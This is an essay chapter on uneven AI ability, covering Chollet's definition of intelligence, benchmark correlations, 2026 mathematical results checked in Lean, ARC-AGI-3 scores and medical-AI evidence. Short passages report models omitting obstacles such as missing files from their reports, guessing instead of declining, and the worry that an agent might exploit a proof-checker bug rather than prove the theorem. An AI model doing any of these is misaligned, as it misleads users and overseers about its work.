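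Psychologists disagree about why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Spearman attributed this to a general factor, g, which he thought of as a kind of mental energy. Some think that each test draws on many small mental processes, and that different tests share some of them. Others think that abilities help each other grow during childhood. Schooling strengthens the link between abilities because schools teach subjects in a fixed order, so someone who can solve differential equations has already spent years on arithmetic.

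None of these causes has to apply to a machine. Engineers can start with the hard task and skip what a person would have learned first. Deep Blue's designers, for example, didn't have to teach it to read. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, points out that researchers in the 1970s expected a chess program to need planning, memory and several kinds of learning, because human players do. Those abilities are enough to learn chess, but a program can play chess without them.

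### Performance, skill and first steps

The roboticist Rodney Brooks describes the mistake as confusing performance with competence. Performance is how well someone does the task we are watching, and competence is the wider ability we infer from it. In Brooks's (2017) example, if a stranger in a foreign city gives us confident, sensible directions, we go on to ask them how to pay on the bus. We also generalize from failures. If a shop assistant sends us to the garden tools for an electrical fitting, we ask somebody else where the bathroom fixtures are.

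A chess engine shows the problem with inferring a machine's other abilities from its skill at one task. It plays better than any human, but it can do nothing except play chess as its developers defined it. Brooks notes that a good human player can adapt to a small change in the rules, while Deep Blue and AlphaGo could not.

His other example is now dated. A person who says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee can also say what shape a Frisbee is and whether a three-month-old can play. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could not answer such questions, but language models that accept pictures now answer them easily. These models have much more of the competence that their performance suggests than the older programs did, so how far competence can be inferred from performance now has to be measured.

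Chollet distinguishes skill from intelligence. He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what was built into the system, how much practice it had and how far the tasks differ from what it practised. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice at unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

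By this definition, developers can make a system more skilled without making it more intelligent. They can build in knowledge, as Deep Blue's designers did, or supply huge amounts of practice, such as the 45,000 years of play that Chollet cites for OpenAI Five. As an extreme case, he imagines a program that stores a huge table of game situations, each with a good move, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar entry. With enough entries, the program could master any video game, but mastering one would not prepare it for another.

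Chollet also separates the procedure that learns from the program it produces. Any intelligence in AlphaZero's case lies in the training procedure, not the finished networks, and even that procedure needed far more practice than a person gets. Chollet wrote in 2019 that, as far as he knew, AlphaGo and AlphaZero had found no use outside board games. Their successors have since been used for video compression and matrix multiplication, which shows that the procedure was more general than it appeared in 2019.

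Language models are harder to assess because they have trained on so much text that practice could explain their success on almost any familiar test, and outsiders usually can't inspect that text. Solving new Olympiad problems is better evidence, but it doesn't measure efficiency, because nobody knows how much related practice the models had. A model could be more useful than any human expert and still score lower than one on Chollet's definition. He accepts that skill is the right measure for someone who only wants a fixed task done well, but the ability to learn matters more for unforeseen tasks.

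The "first-step fallacy" is the mistaken assumption that all AI programs lie on a single path to general intelligence, so that any improvement brings the goal closer. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) takes the phrase from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who took it from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared the assumption to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

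The comparison suits Deep Blue, which people hailed as the first step of a revolution but left little that anyone could reuse. Mitchell also lists a description of the language model GPT-3 as a "step toward general intelligence". That description has held up much better, since later language models handle a far wider range of tasks, including Olympiad mathematics. A first step can therefore be real progress toward general ability. Unlike with Deep Blue, developers could enlarge and improve the same kind of system as GPT-3, and it kept gaining new abilities.

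Mitchell also discusses Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that computers can reach adult level at checkers or intelligence tests fairly easily, while a one-year-old's perception and movement are very hard to reproduce. This undermines in particular the assumption that a machine that can do a hard task can also do easier ones, because people rank tasks by how hard they are for humans.

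### What people expect after one answer

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) measured how strongly people rely on this ranking. They collected 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test and gave samples of them to adults online, who got 67% right on average. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% right. It failed a little under a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty, so how hard people found a question didn't help predict whether ChatGPT would fail it.

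The researchers then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's answers and 222 others to predict those of a randomly chosen person. For each additional ten percentage points of people who had got a question wrong, participants lowered their estimate by 6.5 points for a person and by 3.2 points for ChatGPT. They expected questions that are hard for people to be harder for ChatGPT too, but by about half as much. They lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy question than when it failed a hard one, and were more impressed when it got a hard question right than when it got an easy one right.

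Experience didn't fully correct this. In another experiment, participants assigned 60 questions one at a time to either a human or an AI and saw whether each answer was right. The humans got 78% of the easy questions and 23% of the hard ones right, while the AI got 66% of both. Participants then chose who would answer ten more questions of each kind. Giving the easy ones to humans and the hard ones to the AI would produce about 14.4 right answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 for giving them all to the AI.

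When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants used it for everything and 55% made the best choice. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 15% used it for everything and 73% made the best choice. Each group had fewer than 60 people, and the researchers had picked the success rates to make overuse as likely as possible. The result shows that people can keep making the mistake through 60 rounds of feedback, but it doesn't show how common the mistake is at work.

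People can also trust an AI too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents mistakes made by a parenting-advice chatbot, most of whose answers were very useful. If someone asks which car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat is as useless as one about baby food, but the second is a stranger mistake for a person to make. Among parents who saw the stranger mistakes, 39% asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw more understandable ones. Few used it afterwards, about 6 people (1.3%) in the first group and 15 (3.3%) in the second.

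Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them a model's answer to a different question, and then asked again. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles, and the survey produced 18,972 of these before-and-after comparisons. When the questions were paired at random, most people didn't change their estimates. They rarely thought, for example, that knowing about a television comedy had anything to do with arithmetic.

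But when people did see a connection between abilities, it could mislead them. Llama-2 70B, an open model, correctly tracked football players' positions as they swapped places, then failed an almost identical puzzle. It also calculated an economic quantity correctly but got a basic arithmetic problem wrong.

Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model on the survey to estimate what people would expect, then compared its estimates with eight models' actual answers. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 fitted expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, it came last, scoring 0.379. They conclude that more capable models can do worse where mistakes matter more, because people trust these models with questions the models can't answer.

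The numbers support a more limited conclusion, that GPT-4's mistakes were about as hard to foresee as those of much weaker models. In the second comparison, all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, so last place means little. The formula also divides by the weighted number of right and wrong answers, so GPT-4 gets almost no credit for making fewer mistakes. On questions that GPT-4 got wrong, people would on average have put its chance of success at around 60%.

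*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to go together, and still do after seeing evidence against it. This is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing else about a system. Dreyfuss and Raux warn that their ChatGPT results don't describe the best models. If the questions that are hard for people are also hard for a newer model, people's expectations of it will be more accurate.

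### Correct definitions, wrong examples

School exams can be short because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions reveal the error. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of questions a keystone if only people who understand the concept can answer all of them correctly. A language model might answer the same questions correctly and still misunderstand the concept, if it can go wrong in ways that people don't. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the sham Potemkin villages.

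"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether models that could define a concept could also use it. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were judged correct. After defining a concept correctly, the models failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example that met certain conditions, and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. They were wrong about 27% of the time when they only had to say whether something was an example. The paper reports this last rate as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that guessing would score 1. In one case GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

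The comparison with people is the weak part of the study, because no people took the test. Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that anyone who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes. That is convincing for rhymes but less so for game theory, where many students can recite a definition before they can apply it. The researchers partly address this objection by also requiring a model to classify several examples correctly before crediting it with understanding, but its later answers improved only modestly.

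The researchers also tested whether models were consistent. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then had to classify it in a separate conversation. On a scale where 0 means no contradictions and 1 is as bad as guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64, while two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, scored 0.04 and 0.03. Yet DeepSeek-R1 failed 52% of the editing tasks, more than GPT-4o did, so being consistent didn't make it good at applying concepts. All these models date from early 2025 or before, and their failure rates shouldn't be assumed to apply to current ones. The study still shows that a test designed for people may not measure the same thing in a model, so researchers need to check whether it does.

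### When scores rise together

However, there is strong evidence that language models that do well on one test usually do well on others, and the pattern is stronger than in people. Krakauer analysed 19 models' scores on five tests, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science, and found that one factor explained 90% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models and ten tests. Krakauer also cites a study by Ilić and Gignac, who found about 66% among 591 models. The research group Epoch AI relies on this pattern for its Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one number for each model.

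A language model's scores on some tests can help predict its scores on others. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan and colleagues reduced the scores of 77 models on seven tests to three underlying numbers per model. Using only weaker models, they predicted how stronger ones would do on complex tasks outside the seven. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that these predictions were more accurate than ones based on a model's size and the computing used to train it. So if a new language model sets a record in mathematics, it is reasonable to expect above-average results in programming.

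Part of the pattern arises because newer models are better at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over release dates, the main factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, which is still high. The rest may have more to do with how developers work than with any general ability in the models. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of text and try to improve on all the well-known tests at once. A developer who trained a model for a single test could get a high score on that test and low scores on the others. The link between abilities doesn't hold at all for a chess engine, which can't attempt any of the five tests.

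Krakauer also looked at what remained after he removed the main factor. Models that were unusually good at competition mathematics for their overall level tended to be unusually good at graduate science, and the same was true of school arithmetic and programming. Most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, which he takes as a sign of specialisation. But the method itself forces the average to about −0.25 if the five tests count about equally in the main factor, because what is left of each model's scores must then add up to roughly zero. The two pairs of related tests are better evidence of specialisation, though 19 models are too few to be sure.

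Even a perfect correlation between tests wouldn't show which questions a particular model will get wrong, because it only compares models with each other. Suppose one test has 100 hard questions, and a second has an easier question on the same subject for each of them. Three models take both tests, and the first gets 50 right on each, the second 70 and the third 90. The correlation between the tests is 1, and a single factor explains all the variation, but each model could still have missed some of the easier questions whose harder versions it got right.

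The third model failed ten hard questions and ten easy ones. They could fall in the same pairs, as they might for a person who hadn't studied some of the subjects, or they could be scattered at random:

| | Easy question wrong, among the 90 pairs with the hard one right | Easy question wrong, among the 10 pairs with the hard one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in the same pairs | 0 | 10 |
| Failures scattered | 9 | 1 |

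In the first case, a right answer to the hard question guarantees a right answer to the easy one. In the second, the model fails one easy question in ten whether or not it gets the hard one right, so its answer to the hard question doesn't help the user predict its answer to the easy one. Both cases produce identical test scores, so the scores can't distinguish them. ChatGPT 3.5 was closer to the second case on the school mathematics questions, where it failed about as many easy ones as hard ones.

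Higher scores make surprising failures rarer, even if those failures stay just as hard to predict. A model that scored 99% on both tests, with its failures scattered, would miss only one easy question in a hundred. To find out whether a real model's failures are scattered, testers have to compare its answers question by question, but tables of benchmark results usually give only the totals.

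## Uneven ability in frontier models

AlphaGo could not read a mathematics question, and Watson needed a new collection of texts and new programs before it could answer questions about patients. Questions about what else these systems could do were therefore mostly about systems that nobody had built yet. The mathematical victories since 2025 belong to general-purpose language models, which also write software and answer letters. People can now test the same models on other work, and the results have been very uneven.

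### Two Olympiads

General systems replaced specialised ones as winners in one year. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, DeepMind's AlphaProof, a descendant of AlphaZero, and a companion program for geometry scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Both programs could only prove theorems. They solved the sixth problem, which only five contestants solved, but failed the fifth, which more contestants solved. The fifth was a puzzle about a snail crossing a board with hidden monsters.

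At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini each solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, scoring 35 points, exactly enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contestants' time limits. The contest's own graders marked Google's proofs and three former medallists marked OpenAI's, because no computer could check proofs in ordinary language. Google had prepared its model for the contest by giving it a collection of good solutions and some general advice on Olympiad problems, though this preparation was far less narrow than AlphaProof's.

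### The results of 2026

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls the conjecture the first somewhat famous problem that a language model had resolved.

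By July, Anthropic's model Fable had helped show that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture was that if a formula for turning one list of numbers into another can be undone near every point, it can be undone everywhere. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026) gives a formula for which this is false, and readers can check it by hand.

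On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The result concerns two numbers calculated from a square table. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There are fast ways to calculate the determinant of a large table, but the proofs establish that there is no comparably fast way to calculate the permanent using only addition and multiplication. Both companies supplied versions in Lean, the proof-checking language that AlphaProof used.

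Three days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, says where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. His proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Within a day, volunteers had confirmed the proof was correct using several independent checking programs, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

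These results involved different amounts of human help. According to a Quanta Magazine comparison summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge guided Claude for months, while most of the results that OpenAI released in bulk in October came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof therefore shows what Claude can do with an expert guiding it. The less famous October results are better evidence of what a model can do alone.

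### Many tries and one strict checker

Mathematics suits language models partly because wrong answers cost so little. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 1% of its attempts, and that the attempts are independent. Someone who reads a single attempt will almost certainly read a wrong proof. If a program can reject the wrong ones, however, the model can keep going, and the chance that at least one of n attempts is right is

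1 − 0.99ⁿ

which passes 95% after 299 attempts.

Checking helps even more inside a long proof. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will write 1,000 steps without a mistake about once in 23,000 tries. If a checker tests each step as it is written and the model redoes the ones that fail, it needs about 1,010 attempts to get all 1,000 right. Nobody could write 17 million correct lines without something like this.

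The reliability of the final answer then depends mostly on the checker. Let p be the share of attempts that are right, and q the share of wrong attempts that the checker lets through. If it accepts all the right ones, an accepted attempt is right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

If 1% of a model's attempts are correct, and a checker passes one wrong attempt in 100, an accepted answer is about as likely to be wrong as right. With the same model and the same error rate, a checker that passes only one wrong attempt in 100,000 makes accepted answers 99.9% reliable.

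The Jacobian counterexample shows how far apart finding and checking can be. In full, it is

F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

A standard calculation gives −2 at every point, so the formula can be undone locally. But (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both produce (−1/4, 0, 0), so the result alone doesn't determine which point went in. A patient school pupil could confirm by hand that both points give the same result. Finding the formula requires 1,329 coefficients to cancel, by Tao's count, while a general polynomial of this degree has only 120 to adjust, and he thinks a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to succeed.

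KataGo has no such help. Its search can reject moves, but it evaluates them with the same network that misjudges rings of stones, so a longer search often repeats the mistake. KataGo also can't take back a bad move. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, only the attacker could try again, and losing training games did it no harm.

A model looking for a proof is in the adversary's position, because it only has to succeed once. A model that screens payments all day is in KataGo's. This is why the mathematical results, impressive as they are, say little about how often the same models make mistakes in work that nobody checks. They do say something about ability, since repeated attempts are useless to a model whose chance of success is zero. (Random typing would also prove the Riemann hypothesis eventually, but not before the sun burned out.)

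### What a Lean check covers

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics, in practice with a computer. The check applies to the statement as written in the code, which may differ from the one people have in mind.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show how a formal statement can differ from the theorem it is meant to express. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard writes two lines of Lean that look like this theorem but use Lean's natural numbers, which include 0. The statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though it would reject any proof of it. An expert would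 spot the mistake at once in two lines, but other theorems need thousands of lines of definitions before anyone can state them.

OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers, 290 of which came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of those 290 does not state or prove the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Three papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. They make up less than 1% of the papers without code, but that figure includes only errors found so far.

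A paper's written proof can also differ from its code. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on the Navier–Stokes result, about fluid flow, that OpenAI announced in September. They found that the Lean proof, which a computer checked, does not correspond to the written one, so the computer's check is no evidence that the written proof is correct.

The Riemann proof avoided most of these difficulties. Experts had already vetted the statement for Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code themselves. The checkers could still have had a bug. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs during 2026, and that people began to wonder whether an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing the proof. He has never seen an agent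 do this without being asked. Still, submitting millions of attempts to a checker amounts to a search for its weaknesses, even if nobody intended one, much like the adversary's search for weaknesses in KataGo. Breitner wrote a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept false proofs, and volunteers used it on Alpöge's code.

A 940-page draft of a proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI, went online the same day. A colleague had been reading it for months. About eight hours after it appeared, readers reported problems that AI models had helped them find.

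Few other fields have a check as strict as Lean's. Software tests miss some bugs. The nearest equivalent for a business plan is to carry it out and see the results.

### Jagged ability

In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues gave 758 employees of the Boston Consulting Group realistic consulting work, with or without help from GPT-4. On 18 tasks, such as developing an idea for a new shoe and writing the press release, those with GPT-4 worked about 25% faster, and graders rated their answers about 40% higher. In another task, the consultants had to advise a company using a spreadsheet and some interviews, and 84% of those without GPT-4 got the right answer, compared with 60 to 70% of those with it.

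The researchers described a "jagged technological frontier" because tasks that seem about equally hard to people can fall on either side of what an AI can do. Others soon called the models themselves jagged, meaning that they do some tasks much better than others that people find equally hard. In the experiment, experienced professionals couldn't tell where the frontier was, and many of them trusted GPT-4's wrong answer. The researchers had chosen the spreadsheet task so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how common such tasks are.

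GPT-4 is long out of date, but people still use the word "jagged" because later models have also been strong at some tasks and weak at others, though the tasks have changed.

### Puzzle games without instructions

In mid-2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol showed unusually uneven ability. It had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, yet it scored 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that people can solve without training.

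ARC-AGI-3 continues a series of tests that Chollet started. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and a few permitted actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that a score of 100% means finishing every level with no more actions than people needed on their first try. They put the best confirmed score at 0.51% when the test came out in March.

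Part of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor performance on ARC-AGI-3 came from the software around the model. In the official set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it has written, not its earlier reasoning. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes changing the software so that the model kept its reasoning between moves and condensed it when it grew too long.

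Later models improved a great deal under both conditions. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December ones from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | With its own notes only | With its reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | no figure |
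| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

On 96% of the levels, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person ARC Prize tested. Models that anyone can run are also gaining this ability. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports that a compressed open model scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard after playing for nine hours on one graphics card.

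So a gap that looked fundamental in March had mostly closed by December. The right-hand figures apply to products that keep the model's reasoning, while a company that switches between several providers' models may get results closer to the left-hand figures.

Like proofs, though, the games provide reliable feedback, since every move tests the model's theory of the game and the result is never misleading. GPT-6 Astra wrote down what it had worked out about a game as compact logical rules. The software of Zeng and colleagues goes further and has a model write the rules as a program, compare the program's predictions with what has happened in the game so far, and correct it. With this software, older models scored about 99% on the public games, though the team reran games with low scores using a stronger model and kept the better score. Rapid progress on these games is good evidence of ability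 on unfamiliar tasks with prompt, accurate feedback, but weaker evidence of ability on tasks without it.

### Guesses and missing files

Models of the same generation often give a wrong answer when they could decline to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often this happens on factual questions. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports that when GPT-6.2 Astra did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time and otherwise declined to answer. At that rate, a model that answered 60 of 100 questions correctly would answer about 24 wrongly and decline to answer 16.

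Other leading models guess far less. In October, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A model could score 0% by declining everything, so the rate is useful only alongside the number of right answers. But the general state of the technology can't explain so large a spread. Argon, which guesses least, also had the lowest December score on puzzles with notes only, so the choice between these models depends on which failing matters more.

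Models' mistakes at work are harder to count. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated office tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. If a model is asked to summarize five contracts, can open only four, and doesn't say so, the summary looks finished and the reader has no reason to check it. OpenAI has added instructions to Codex, its programming agent, that substantially reduce these omissions, which suggests that the models can report obstacles but often don't.

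The best-known measurement of AI on paid work as a whole dates from October 2025, when the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI gave AI agents 240 projects that freelancers had been paid to do, in fields such as architecture, video and game design. The best agent completed 2.5% of them to a standard that a client would accept. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to over 80% in less time than has passed since then, so the result is no guide to what models can do in late 2026. It does show that AI agents still failed at nearly all of this work a few months after the Olympiad gold medals.

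### Closing gaps or moving ones

Optimists can point to several gaps that have closed. Language models now answer the questions about pictures that image programs could not answer in 2017, altered wording seems to hurt the strongest models far less than it hurt their predecessors, and the puzzle games went unsolved for less than a year. Predictions that AI would not do something soon have fared badly in 2026. According to Williams, Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the famous Millennium problems, might come in 2050, and professional forecasters gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. On this reading, uneven ability is a stage in a system's improvement, and the remaining gaps will close too.

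The other reading is that the gaps move to wherever nobody can check the answer. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, called GPT-6 Astra impressive but expected plenty of problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He suspects that such models do best where answers can be verified (*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Williams raises the possibility of models that solve the hardest mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. A plausible cause is that where a program can recognise a right answer, developers can reward the model for millions of them. Elsewhere they have to rely on people or other models to judge the result, and a judge who sees only summaries of the contracts will probably prefer the one that looks complete.

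The missing files fit this second account well, but the guessing doesn't. Factual questions have known answers, so developers could penalise wrong guesses automatically, and the Gemini models' low rates suggest that some training procedure discourages them. If training rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones no more than "I don't know", a model learns to guess, even when the answers are easy to check. This gap would then result from what developers chose to reward.

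Part of the disagreement is over how to measure the gap. Suppose a model fails 20% of checkable tasks and 40% of uncheckable ones, and its successor fails 1% and 10%. The gap has narrowed from 20 percentage points to 9. But failures used to be twice as common on uncheckable tasks as on checkable ones and are now ten times as common, so nearly all the failures a user meets will be hard to notice.

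To find out which account is right, researchers would need pairs of tasks that take skilled people the same amount of time, where only one task in each pair can be checked automatically. They could pair a proof in Lean with a legal argument, or a program that must pass a set of tests with a design that must please a client. Experts would grade the tasks that can't be checked automatically, without knowing whether a person or a model did the work. The researchers would then give the same pairs to several generations of models, with the same software around them, and keep the tasks secret so that nobody could train for them. If the gaps are closing, failures should fall at a similar rate on both kinds of task. If the gaps are moving, each generation should show a wider gap between the two kinds, with the tasks that lack an automatic check falling further behind.

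Developers could test the proposed cause more directly by building a checker for a task that has lacked one, training one copy of a model with it and another without, and measuring how much of the gap disappears. Some work that can't be checked when it is done can also be checked later. A forecast can be compared with what happened, and after a year it is clear whether a client kept a design or paid someone to redo it. The companies that sell the models are in the best position to collect such records.

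## From test results to benefits in use

In medicine, researchers have collected records of this kind for years, because a wrong answer that looks right can harm a patient. Their studies bear on the last step of the argument from victories, the step from ability to benefit. It contains four claims that news reports often run together:

1. The system is accurate on stored cases, such as old photographs with known diagnoses.
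2. It is accurate on live cases, as patients arrive.
3. People who use it make better decisions than they would without it.
4. Outcomes improve, so that patients end up healthier, or get equally good care for less money or effort.

An archive and a computer are enough to test accuracy on stored cases. For live cases, clinics have to run the system on patients whose diagnosis nobody knows yet. To learn whether decisions improve, researchers have to compare people who have the system with people who don't, and to learn about outcomes they have to follow the patients afterwards, sometimes for years. (IBM sold Watson for Oncology around the world without a completed trial of whether patients did better.)

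Suppose 100 people in a district have an eye disease that will blind them without treatment. Human graders recognise the disease in 80 of them from photographs, and a program tested on stored photographs recognises it in 95. In the clinic, the program rejects the photographs of 20 people as too poor to grade and recognises the disease in 76 of the other 80. Staff tell the 20 to go to a hospital for an examination, and half of them do, so the screening finds 86 people in all. But the hospital can treat only 70 in time, the same number it would have treated with human graders. The program therefore finds 15 more people than the graders on stored photographs and 6 more in the clinic, but saves no additional person's sight. If the hospital could treat all 86, the program would save the sight of 6 more people than the graders would.

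### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can lead to blindness, but doctors can usually prevent blindness if they find the damage early. In 2016 Varun Gulshan and colleagues at Google reported that a program could grade photographs of the retina about as well as eye doctors. On a set of roughly 10,000 photographs, it caught 97.5% of the cases that needed a referral and cleared 93.4% of the rest.

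The program also did well on photographs from Thailand, where Google hoped to use it. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared it with graders from the national screening programme on 25,326 images. The program caught 97% of the cases needing referral, compared with 74% for the graders, but raised slightly more false alarms. These were still stored cases, though, and the comparison left out every photograph too poor to grade.

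Nurses in the clinics had to deal with poor photographs. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the system. Previously, nurses sent the photographs to an eye specialist, and results could take up to ten weeks. The system could give a result while the patient was still there, but only if it accepted the photograph. In the first six months it rejected 21% of 1,838 images. Many clinics had no room they could darken properly. Some of the rejected photographs looked readable to the nurses. Patients without a usable photograph had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey and a day off work. The nurses also had to upload the images, and at one clinic a two-hour internet outage halved the number of people they could screen that day.

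It is safer to reject a blurred photograph than to risk a misdiagnosis, and the system remained accurate on the patients it did grade. The Thai programme ran it on 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020, and specialists re-read every image as a precaution. The system caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists, and their false alarm rates were almost identical.

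The evidence for accuracy on live cases is good, but it doesn't show how many people kept their sight. The programme referred nearly a third of its patients for further care because of eye disease, poor vision or unusable photographs, and the benefit depends on how many of them got treatment in time. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, its account of the fieldwork, Google acknowledges that it can take years to get from first research to a useful product.

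### The forecast about radiologists

Also in 2016, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

Hospitals and medical schools ignored the advice. In 2025 American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology, 4% more than the year before. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 400 radiologists, up 55% since Hinton's forecast. Hinton said that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

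His forecast was partly about accuracy, and on that he was closer to the truth than the job figures suggest. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which an AI program read chest X-rays better than radiologists did. But radiologists who could see the program's predictions did no better than they did without them. They tended to give the predictions too little weight relative to their own first impression.

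The other part was about demand for radiologists, which doesn't depend only on how accurately a program reads scans. Radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, talk to other doctors and carry out procedures. If reading a scan takes less time, doctors may order more scans. In most places, a doctor still has to take responsibility for the report. Demand rose for a decade after the advice was given in 2016, though a program good enough to report without supervision could still reduce it.

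### Breast screening in Sweden

Besides giving radiologists a second opinion, an accurate program can decide how many of them should look at each picture. A Swedish trial called MASAI tested this use, and its results are some of the best evidence of benefit from any medical AI.

Normally two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI. As Lund University explains, the program gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it, and marked suspicious spots for them. Early results, summarised in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), showed that radiologists using AI had 44% less reading to do and found 29% more cancers than with standard reading, 338 compared with 262.

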